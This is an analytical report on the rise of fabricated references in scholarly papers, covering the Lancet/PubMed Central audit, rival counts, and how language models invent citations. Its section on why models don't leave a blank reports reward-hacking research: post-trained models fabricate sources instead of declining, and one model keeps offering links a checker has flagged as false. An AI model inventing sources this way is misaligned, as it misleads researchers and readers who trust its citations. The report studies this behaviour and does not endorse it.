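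Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications came disproportionately from large open-access journals and publishers. If such publishers supplied a growing share of the archive, the average fabrication rate would rise even if no publisher's own rate did.

The shift toward worse journals would have to be enormous to explain the rise, though. Suppose an archive had only two kinds of journal, one with fourteen times the fabrication rate of the other, roughly the gap on the team's CITADEL website. If the worse kind's share of papers rose from 10% to 20%, the average rate would rise by a little over half. For a twelvefold rise, that share would have to go from zero to 85% in two years, and biomedical publishing did not change nearly that much.

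Differences between ordinary journals are also fairly small. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Cornell-led audit, sorted PubMed Central journals into ten groups by impact. The rate of apparently invented references was markedly lower in the top group and markedly higher in the bottom group. In the other eight groups it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern, so a shift of papers among these groups could at most roughly double the average.

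A paper with more references has more chances to include a fabricated one, but there is no sign that reference lists grew enough to explain the rise. The audit checked an average of about 39 references per paper, and that average would have had to reach about 500 by the end of 2025 to account for the rise. The PubMed Central sample that Zhao and colleagues used, which goes back to 2020, averages 51 references per paper, the same as the audit's average before it dropped references without a PMID.

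PubMed Central began taking in preprints from all research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in January 2023, according to its change log. That was the audit's first month, too early to explain a rise that began in mid-2024. In July 2025 the NIH stopped letting publishers delay free access to the papers it funds by up to 12 months, so papers from subscription journals entered the archive sooner. Only those with a suitable licence would enter the subset that the audit searched. If they changed the average at all, they probably lowered it, given where Topaz says the fabrications are concentrated.

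A change in how references get their PMIDs is the most serious of the archive explanations, because the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it had a PMID. If one fabricated reference in 100 had a PMID in 2023 and one in 20 had one in 2025, the audit would show a fivefold rise even if authors had invented no more references than before. Such a change could happen if publishers' software matched references more loosely or if chatbots supplied more PMIDs.

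In March 2025, PubMed Central announced that from April, articles downloaded through eFetch, a service for computer programs, would include PMIDs that the archive itself had attached to references. If Topaz's team used eFetch, some of the PMIDs it relied on may have come from the archive rather than from publishers.

This change probably had little effect on the trend, since the rise was under way by mid-2024. If the team downloaded all the papers at about the same time, after April 2025, any extra PMIDs could appear in papers from every year, unless the archive added them only to articles it processed later. Gradual changes at publishers are harder to rule out, and the published figures do not show what share of references had a PMID in each quarter. Even those shares would be incomplete evidence. Nearly all the references are real, so the overall share could stay level while fabricated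 ones became more likely to be given a PMID.

The best evidence against this explanation is a count that changes in PMIDs cannot affect, because it does not use them. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 19.2 million references from a random tenth of recent PubMed Central papers. They measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. The excess grew fastest from mid-2024 and reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. This rise appears in the same archive, and at about the same time, as the one found using PMIDs.

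It does not confirm the twelvefold figure, because subtracting the earlier level leaves a starting point of roughly zero, and no meaningful multiple can be calculated from zero. A change in how references get PMIDs could still have made the Lancet audit's rise look somewhat larger or smaller than it was.

### The first seven weeks of 2026

The final point on the audit's chart covers 1 January to 18 February 2026, and Columbia Nursing marks it as an incomplete period. It spans only seven weeks, and many papers published in that time had probably not reached the archive when the team did the audit, which Retraction Watch dates to February.

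*Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (Wang, 2026) measured how long articles published from January to April in 2025 and 2026 took to appear in PubMed Central. Only 6% to 8% were there within a week. For NIH-funded articles that publishers deposited in their final form, the median wait in 2026 was 36 days. An article published on 10 February would most likely still have been missing from PubMed Central on 18 February.

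Which papers are missing also depends on the journal. Wang found that fully open-access journals had 88% to 94% of their articles in the archive within 120 days. For articles without US government funding in other journals, the share was 16% to 19%. An early snapshot therefore over-represents journals that deposit quickly. The audit's subset consists mostly of openly licensed papers, which reduces the imbalance, but any remaining imbalance would over-represent the large open-access publishers where the fabrications are concentrated. The rates of 56.9 per 10,000 and one paper in 277 may therefore be somewhat too high.

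The figures for early 2026 are also less precise than they would be if the audit's papers were spread evenly over time. About a quarter of the NIH-funded articles from early 2026 that Wang considered were in the archive within 30 days. If the audit likewise had only a quarter of the expected papers for its last period, the one-in-277 figure rests on about 95 affected papers, and its 95% range is one in 230 to one in 350. The last three months of 2025 are a better endpoint for measuring the rise, although some December papers would have been missing too.

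### The absolute level

Fabricated references were still rare after the rise. The overall rate of about one in 24,000 checked references is an average of very different periods. With 39 checked references per paper, the rate was about one in 98,000 in 2023 and one in 7,700 in the last quarter of 2025. At the early-2026 rate, a journal that publishes 500 papers a year would print about two with a fabricated reference that the audit could detect.

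## Why other counts are many times higher

Zhao and colleagues found fabricated references in PubMed Central at a rate that works out to about 1,400 per 10,000 papers in August 2025, against 51 in the Lancet audit for the end of that year. Naddaf and Quill and several groups of computer scientists have also published much higher counts. The main reason is probably the audit's PMID requirement, since a reference to a nonexistent article rarely has a PMID.

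### Measuring the excess

Any program that searches for millions of titles will fail to find some real ones, and taking those failures at face value can go badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, audited 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and called 17% of them "phantoms". By İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers that the software missed because it had garbled the text of the PDFs. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

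Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by not judging individual references. They measured the share of references without a match in each month, treated the level before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 as ordinary error, and attributed the excess after that to language models. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in a similar way, by comparing total deaths with the usual number. The method works only if the share of unmatched references would have stayed the same without language models.

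The team applied it to 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dated January 2020 to August 2025. Besides PubMed Central, they used three preprint collections: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The matching had four steps:

1. A program looked for each title in a combined index of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research. It matched 95.1% of the references.
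2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed entries that probably weren't academic references. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%.
4. They looked up whatever was left in Google Scholar. A reference passed if it had a clear record there, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

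A regression then estimated how far each month's unmatched share was above the earlier level.

| Collection | Papers searched | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central estimate covers the whole archive, not just the sample. Zhao and colleagues put the 2025 total for the four collections at 146,932, assuming that the trends continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August figures, and the same share of the yearly total would be about 94,000. The Lancet audit's published rates imply roughly 2,400 to 2,750 for the same year.

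The SSRN figures are odd. If 767 references are 1.91% of the total, SSRN had only about 40,000 references in August, but its monthly average over the whole period was nearly 400,000. Perhaps Crossref, where the team got the reference lists, had few of the lists for August papers yet. If 767 is instead too low and the true number is nearer 7,500, the yearly total would be much higher. None of this affects the PubMed Central estimate.

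### Two counts of the same archive

Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of those are fabricated, that is about 0.14 per paper, or 1,400 per 10,000 papers. CIDRAP gives the audit's rate for the end of 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000 papers, so the gap is about 27-fold. The gap is probably wider when both rates are taken from the same month, because the audit's rate was still rising. It is about 40-fold or a little more when compared with the audit's 2025 average of 31 to 35.

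Part of the gap exists because the audit checked only about 39 of the 51 references in an average paper. Per checked reference, the gap is 21-fold rather than 27-fold. The rest depends on how many of the unchecked references were fabricated.

If Zhao and colleagues are right and the PMID requirement explains the whole difference between the counts, then 10,000 papers from late 2025 would contain about 1,335 fabricated references that the audit did not check. According to HealthDay, 23% of references had no PMID, which is about 115,000 in 10,000 papers. One in 86 of those would have to be fabricated, and only about 4% of all fabricated references would have a PMID.

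Both numbers seem plausible, since an invented article should get a PMID only through a bad match or a made-up number. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article describes a materials-science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and the rest to pairs of similarly common names. The references' DOIs did not resolve. The commenter reports finding more than 300 other suspicious articles by searching for references that list both Doe and Smith as authors. The audit could not have included the materials-science paper, which is paywalled and outside PubMed, but it would also have skipped references like these in a paper it did include.

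The audit may also have missed some fabricated references that do have PMIDs, which would make its count too low. Nobody knows how many, because the team did not estimate recall. Removing the audit's false alarms would lower its count and slightly widen the gap with the other counts.

Zhao and colleagues could instead have overcounted. Their excess includes the effect of anything that made references harder to match after 2022, even if the cited work is real. For example, a chatbot that reformats a bibliography may reword a real title so heavily that the search fails. The language model would have caused the failed match, but the reference would not be fabricated.

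Works missing from the databases are harder to correct for. Subtracting the earlier level removes them if authors cite them at a steady rate, but if authors start citing more of them, the excess grows. New publications could have the same effect, because databases take time to add them. A paper from August 2025 cites many works from 2024 and 2025. A paper from August 2021 cited works that were just as new, but the databases have since had years to add them. Searching for both sets of references now could make the later paper look worse.

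Even a small change of this kind would matter, because the ordinary failure rate is large compared with the excess. If 1% of PubMed Central references went unmatched before ChatGPT, a rise to 1.27% would produce the whole estimate with no fabricated references.

There is decent evidence against such a drift. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 through late 2022, then rose in all four collections. The team obtained their references in different ways, so a change in one supplier's files could not explain the rise. Slow indexing would affect every collection, but Google Scholar tends to pick up new papers quickly. Slow indexing also would not explain why the excess is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance.

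Two of the matching steps probably make the estimate too low. GPT-4o-mini may discard an invented report as non-academic, and the Google Scholar rule accepts a fabricated reference once several papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found that entries that papers cite but that can't be traced to any publication have multiplied since 2024.

Two fairly small manual checks would settle most of this question. The first is to search for the titles of 2,000 references without PMIDs, taken from late-2025 papers in the audit's subset. About 23 should be fabricated if the PMID requirement explains the gap, and about two if the true rate is one in 1,000. At five minutes each, the searches would take one person roughly a month. The second is to check a matching sample from 2021, which would show how many nonexistent works authors cited before ChatGPT.

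The other way to test whether slow indexing explains the excess is to take the references that Zhao and colleagues could not match and count only those with a listed publication year of 2019 or earlier. Databases have had plenty of time to add works that old, so if the excess remains, slow indexing is not the cause.

### *Nature*'s estimate of 110,000 publications

Naddaf and Quill describe a count that *Nature*'s news team made with Grounded AI, whose Veracity software looks up references in scholarly databases and across the web. The count doesn't require PMIDs or an earlier baseline. The company took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

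Grounded AI gave each publication a risk score based on how many references had major faults and how closely those faults resembled the mistakes AI makes. The company had studied those mistakes by generating 20,000 synthetic papers with two AI models. The journalists then checked the 100 highest-scoring publications by hand, following the links, searching the web and looking through the archives of the cited journals.

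In 65 of the 100, at least one reference seemed to point to a work that does not exist. Another 22 had suspicious references that turned out to be genuine. The remaining 13 were unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

Sixty-five out of 4,000 is about 1.6%. Applying that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives about 114,000, which is where the feature's "more than 110,000" comes from. Naddaf and Quill call it a rough estimate.

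Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, since a count of 65 is compatible with a true average of 50 to 83, or about 88,000 to 145,000 publications. If all 13 unclear cases were also invalid, the estimate would rise to about 137,000.

The journalists also left a few hundred lower-risk publications unchecked. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a similar search of conference papers, with the results checked by hand. Of the papers with only one suspicious reference, 5% cited a nonexistent work, as did 14% of those with two. If 300 unchecked publications in *Nature*'s sample had similar rates, they would add 16 to 43 cases to the sample and bring the estimated total to between 142,000 and 190,000.

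The sample does not represent the whole literature either. It comes entirely from five large publishers, and Sage counts for as much as Elsevier. The equal weighting probably matters little, since the analysis found no clear trend across the five. Leaving out smaller publishers may matter more. Weber-Boer of Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher, because big publishers have more resources for checking citations.

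The estimate is weaker as a count of references that AI invented, because *Nature* did not run the same check on papers from before ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered earlier papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and found at least one invalid citation in an average of 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024. One paper from 2022 cited a work supposedly presented at a 2021 systems conference, but the proceedings contain no such paper. If journals had a similar background rate, about 36 of *Nature*'s 65 cases, or just over half, might have happened without AI. The real share is probably smaller, because Grounded AI's scoring favoured mistakes typical of AI and *GhostCite* also counted real works with badly wrong details. Running Veracity on 4,000 publications from 2019 would measure the background rate directly.

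Even so, *Nature*'s result makes the estimate by Zhao and colleagues more believable. In their PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points over the study period. That is close to *Nature*'s 1.6%, which is based on references that people looked up one by one. The true share of biomedical papers from 2025 with a fabricated reference is therefore probably above 1%, compared with 0.2% in the Lancet audit.

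### Computer-science conferences

Counts from computer science are in the same range, though each team used a different definition and searched a different part of the reference lists.

Sakai and colleagues studied papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three series of conferences on language processing. They extracted 741,656 references but followed up only those that appeared to cite papers from ACL conferences or arXiv. Their program found no good title match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked those papers by hand, stopping at the first nonexistent work in each, and found one in 295 papers. They would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal, for example, so their rates are minimums. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, they found a nonexistent work cited in 3.7% of papers.

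Xu and colleagues followed up every kind of academic reference. Their program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged ones. Just over half were real academic works, and another 19% were websites, blogs or similar sources. The other 739 were invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace. Some of the rest had nothing to do with AI. For example, 16 papers cited a real article on image recognition under the same wrong title, an error the researchers traced to the "cite" button on a conference website.

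Xu and colleagues also checked 400 of the references their program had passed and found no invalid ones. But finding none in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references, over twenty times the number they found.

Denny and colleagues searched even more narrowly. They found 73,968 references in recent computing-education papers that matched no record in the ACM library, but followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue. They also examined matched references whose authors looked wrong. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

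Two more counts cover NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes a search by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own program, RefChecker, to examine accepted papers from NeurIPS and three other conferences.

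| Count | Papers examined | What qualifies | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | No such work found, or a similar one with at least two key details wrong; checked by hand | 2.6% (0.28% in 2024) |
| Xu and colleagues | 14,607 from eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable work, or a real one with a badly wrong title; checked by hand | 1.6% (0.89% on average in 2020–2024) |
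| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Citation that GPTZero confirmed as hallucinated | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two references to nonexistent works or with substantially wrong authors; automated | About 5% |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 in computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | Demonstrably false details, including false authors on a real title; checked by hand | 0.3% (2.3% at the 2026 Technical Symposium) |

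The two NeurIPS figures show how much the method matters, because both cover papers from the same conference in the same year. GPTZero found at least 100 hallucinated citations, in 51 papers according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, or 53 according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). Either count is about 1% of papers. Russinovich and colleagues got about 5%, even though they counted a paper only if it had at least two bad references.

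Their definition explains some of the difference, because it includes real works with substantially wrong author lists, which the Lancet definition classes as reference errors. Such cases can be common. Of the 30 bad references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 were real titles with at least some false authors. If the same proportion held at NeurIPS, including them would a little more than double the count.

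False alarms may explain some of the rest. Russinovich and colleagues call their cases "likely" hallucinations, which RefChecker identifies by searching databases and then the web. When Badalova and Mayr tried the program on 104 references they had verified by hand, it caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Some of those flags may have been minor warnings that would not count as hallucinations in the conference study. GPTZero reported only the cases it had confirmed, so its 1% is probably too low. The share of NeurIPS 2025 papers that cite nonexistent works most likely lies between the two figures. Checking a few hundred of RefChecker's cases by hand would narrow the range.

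## How language models come to invent references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. It writes a reference from memory in the same way, from the first author's surname to the last digit of the DOI. It does not look the work up, so it can produce a correctly formatted reference to a work that does not exist.

Take the invented article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session interventions for mental health. Nobody recorded how the AI system arrived at it, but the steps were probably something like this:

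1. The text so far was about brief therapy for teenagers, which made Schleider a likely first author and two past co-authors, Abel and Weisz, likely to follow.
2. A review of the current state of a field is usually recent, and 2022 was recent.
3. The names made words from their real titles likely, and "Current status and future directions" is a stock ending for a review article.
4. That ending called for a review journal.
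5. An annual journal publishes one volume a year, so the year more or less settled the volume number. A page range of ordinary length followed.
6. The model reproduced the usual opening of the journal's DOIs and made up the rest.

Each part of the reference fits the parts before it, so the entry looks convincing. A model that writes straight through also can't change the authors after adding a title they never wrote.

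### Famous papers and obscure ones

Models produce correct references by the same process. If a paper has been cited thousands of times, its details appear thousands of times in nearly the same form in the text the model learned from, so the real details are the most likely continuation at every step. The details of a paper cited only twice rarely appear in that text, so the most likely continuation is one typical of papers on that subject.

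*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested how well three models could identify who wrote academic papers in eight fields. In every field, all three models gave false authors less often for papers with more citations. For papers with two citations or fewer, the error rate was above 98%. Niimi (2025) found a similar pattern for whole references, according to Rao and Callison-Burch's *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

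This problem is worse for specialists. A paper on a narrow surgical question, like the one on joining the ureters to the bowel, needs references to rarely cited work, which language models recall least accurately.

When models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often, judging by the earlier studies that Rao and Callison-Burch summarise. Volume and page numbers are unreliable too. In one of those studies, Chelli and colleagues (2024) found that only 16% to 20% of the DOIs in medical references were accurate. A model can guess much of a title from the paper's subject, but most of a DOI's digits are unrelated to the subject, and a single wrong digit is enough to break the DOI.

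The same habit affects who gets credit. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references disproportionately name men and scholars who are already prominent. Prominent scholars are overrepresented because the names that appear most often in writing about a field are the most likely to follow a claim about it. The bias towards men may have a similar cause, if men wrote more of the much-cited older literature. The six models in *Citing Less Critically* (2026) cited older papers than human authors did in the same places, even when the comparison excluded everything published since 2024.

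Researchers named in invented references may gain little from them, because a nonexistent paper has no record to which the citation can be added, except sometimes in Google Scholar.

### Why the model doesn't leave a blank

Language models rarely leave a gap where a careful researcher who could not remember a reference would, partly because of how they are trained. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued that standard training and evaluation reward guessing in this way, as Naboulsi recounts in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

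Naboulsi tested the idea on models with public weights, which allowed a comparison of versions from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source, so any citation a model gave for them was false.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the raw models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three raw models in the original set, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer raised fabrication less than asking for citations did, so length alone does not explain the increase. The models almost never declined, even when the prompt allowed them to.

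The 56.7% should not be taken as an everyday rate, since two thirds of the questions were meant to be hard or impossible. The models were also fairly small by current standards. The cause of the fabrication is still unsettled. Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because training rewarded them for looking well sourced, post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. The simpler explanation is that assistants learn to follow instructions, so they give sources when a user asks for them, whether or not they have any.

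### Rates from 2023 to 2025

The most quoted figures are now old. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) found that 47% of references in medical content were fabricated. In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan and Malki (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. Google's Bard supplied none. Of the 500 references from the other five, 169 (34%) had false titles.

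Linardon and colleagues used GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of 2024 and early 2025, to write six reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of its 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI, so about 44% of all the references were both real and correct. ChatGPT-5 did better on orthopaedic recommendations, fabricating about 7% of its references.

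The figures of 55%, 18%, 20% and 7% can't be read as a trend because they come from different tasks. *GhostCite*, by Xu and colleagues, tested 13 models and found rates from 14% to 95%. A model that can list the standard papers on depression may fail badly on a rare disease, and a study's choice of topics can easily affect the result more than its choice of model.

### The models of late 2026

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used the original prompts to retest 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the claims was Walters and Wilder's 55% fabrication rate. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some other models still did.

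On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", which probably refers to this work. Stephen Turner was slightly more cautious in a blog post about the work three weeks earlier. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), he says that the best models are at or approaching zero hallucinated references.

Queen and Zou's formal verdict is weaker than the headline, because they call a claim "expired" once the fitted trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The original figure was 55%, so the claim would have counted as expired even with a fabrication rate of 11%. They also found that hallucinations in niche subjects have weakened but not disappeared. A model writing a general literature review can stick to famous references, but it does not have that freedom when an author needs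 support for one particular sentence. In September 2026, Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models on the harder task of supplying missing biomedical references and called the results "unreliable" in the title of their paper.

Language models seem to produce more faulty references when prompts set stricter citation requirements. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) tested Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which wrote 36 academic-style documents. Invalid or inconsistent references increased as the requirements became stricter. With no requirements, the usual fault was an unsupported claim. The study is small, and its "inconsistent" references include real works with wrong details. The result is still plausible, because a model that can recall five papers on a topic may invent another fifteen if the prompt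 demands twenty.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal research, cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Queen and Zou's best results come from models released well after GPT-5.1, so the two findings are compatible and suggest that much of the improvement is recent.

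Which model an author uses probably matters more than the year. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited from memory. All 13 proprietary models invented few or none, as did two large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, invented 19% of the sections it cited. Laws are an easier test than journal articles, because a country has a limited number of them and other texts quote them often. *Citing Less Critically* looked up academic citations from six models, including GPT-5.1, in Dimensions, a large research database, and matched between 39.5% and 81.9% of them, depending on the model. Citations without a match may still be real.

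So the headline is probably right for the best models on broad questions. It is premature for authors who use small or outdated models, or who need references on obscure points. It also has little bearing on references already in print, since any models used for papers published by early 2026 date from 2025 or earlier.

### What web search changes

A model with web search can retrieve a real record before it writes a reference. The most likely next word is then the one in the record, so the model mostly has to copy. However, it still generates the reference word by word, and it may use what it learned in training to fill in whatever the search did not find.

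Rao and Callison-Burch measured how accurately models copy references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on, the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for an entry for each in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that mistakes clustered in certain entries. If the mistakes had fallen at random across the nine details scored, only about one in five entries would have been perfect, far fewer than the actual number. Some flawed entries had a single wrong number or formatting detail, while others had the wrong authors, title and venue because the model had described a different work.

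Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models still rely on memory even when they can search. That probably explains part of the gap, but their figures suggest that search engines are also slow to pick up new papers. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, so it could not have remembered AI papers from 2025 or 2026, yet it scored 59.7% on those from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026.

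Search does not stop models from inventing web addresses either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links given by ten systems, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, had a pooled rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent but only 3.5% for OpenAI's. These are rates for links, and a reference with a false link may still name a real paper.

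When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a program that tests links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged as false.

### Taking the reference out of the model's hands

Letting ordinary software handle the references is more reliable. Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit first search an index of real publications. A language model then summarises the results, and code checks each citation against the retrieved papers, which catches invented ones.

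Aaron Tay, the Singapore librarian, tested 100 references from tools of this kind and concluded that they almost never invent one. He explains that this is because code, rather than the model, verifies the references. The sample is small, and even finding no invented references would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But earlier work supports his conclusion. In 2024, Aljamaan and Malki gave Elicit and SciSpace, another academic tool, a hallucination score of 1, where higher scores meant more hallucination. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 11, as did Bing's chatbot, which could search the web.

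Software can also repair references after a model has written them. Rao and Callison-Burch built a program called clibib that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the publication's record without using a language model. When the models revised their entries against these records, the share of entries that were entirely correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revision worked best as a separate step after the search. Models that searched and revised in a single step more often introduced errors into details that had been correct. The program was less reliable for medical papers. When the researchers used it to build their answer key, it returned a valid record for only about half of them, largely because of paywalls, so the researchers had to turn to PubMed.

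A code check copies any errors in the index it uses, such as a wrong year or a missing author, and Tay found minor errors of this sort. Some indexes also contain works that don't exist. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes one that has 43 citations in Google Scholar and is credited to researchers who had published on roughly the same topic. A tool that accepted Google Scholar's record as proof would pass this reference. Tay warns against assuming that it started with a language model.

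The check also does not establish that a paper supports the claim. That was the other problem that remained in Tay's test, and it may be much the larger one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but 45.2% were real and did not support the model's claim. If the same happens with medical references, better models and tools will replace fabricated references with real ones that do not support the claim, which are harder to spot.

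### References that nobody asked for

Many authors get references from a chatbot without asking for them. A chatbot asked to improve a manuscript's English usually writes out the whole text again, including the reference list. It normally copies the references correctly, because the original wording is the most likely continuation, but it isn't guaranteed to. It may also add a citation where the author had none, since citations tend to follow claims in academic prose.

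A false reference got into Topaz's own commentary this way, and a psychologist in San Francisco told Retraction Watch about a similar case in March 2026. She had kept her real sources in an online reference manager, but she used AI among other tools to refine the paper, and each round produced false references. She deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find. Then, she said, she accidentally submitted the wrong draft. The reference manager could not prevent the error because the false references entered the text after she had used it.

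Reworking the reference list itself is riskier still. A model asked only to change the format may also fill in a missing page range from memory. Asking a model to update the references is worse, because that calls for new papers, which training data covers least. In May 2024, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2024) linked to a report of a journal taking "corrective actions" after an author had used ChatGPT to update references.

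Translation can make real references untraceable. If a chatbot translates the titles of Spanish or Chinese articles into English, its versions may differ from the English titles the journals registered.

Even a very low error rate can produce a false reference when an author puts a manuscript through a chatbot repeatedly. Suppose a model invents or corrupts one reference in 1,000 each time it rewrites a list. Five rounds of polishing a list of 40 means 200 rewritten references, and the probability of at least one false entry is about 18%. An author who checked the list only before the first round would miss it.

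## Testing whether language models caused the rise

Topaz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models caused the rise. Columbia Nursing says the sharpest increase coincided with the rise of AI writing tools. Practical Neurology reports that the audit could not determine the cause. The team's letter lists careless use of AI as a possible cause, along with paper mills, deliberate misconduct and changes in indexing. Topaz told 林 that the causes compound each other, since false references from a chatbot or a paper mill reach print only because journals don't check for them.

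These causes also overlap when a paper mill writes its papers with ChatGPT, so it is more useful to ask whether the rise would have happened without language models. Paper mills were in business long before ChatGPT, yet the audit found a fabricated reference in only one in 2,828 papers from 2023.

Language models could easily have produced enough false references to account for the rise. By August 2025, the excess of untraceable references in PubMed Central was 0.27%, according to Zhao and colleagues. If one in five references supplied by chatbots were fabricated, as with GPT-4o in the mental-health experiment, and authors caught none of the fabrications, chatbots would need to supply only about 1.4% of all references to produce that excess, or less than one per paper. At ChatGPT-5's fabrication rate of 7%, they would need to supply about two per paper. Authors do catch some fabrications,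 so the true number would be higher, but it doesn't need to be implausibly high.

### Timing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the steep rise began about 18 months later, in mid-2024. The Lancet letter attributes this delay to the time publication takes. As CIDRAP quotes it, language models "became broadly available in late 2022 and 2023", and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so AI-assisted papers would appear from mid-2024 onward.

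The dates fit only if the delay is counted from the end of 2023. A paper submitted on the day ChatGPT was released would have come out between March and June 2023. Papers published at the start of July 2024 were submitted between mid-December 2023 and late March 2024, more than a year after the release. Publication time therefore explains three to seven months of the delay. Writing a paper and depositing it in the archive could explain a few more.

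Preprints are a bigger problem for this explanation, because authors post them without waiting for peer review. If journals had delayed the rise, it should have appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN several months before it appeared in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024 in all four. The rise came no earlier, and perhaps later, among language processing researchers, who presumably tried ChatGPT before most biomedical researchers did. Sakai and colleagues found few affected papers at the field's conferences in 2024, and half of those they found were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they examined.

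Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason for the delay. Researchers began writing with language models in early 2023, but AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically came later. However, search should make chatbots invent fewer references, and academic search tools like those Tay tested almost never invent any.

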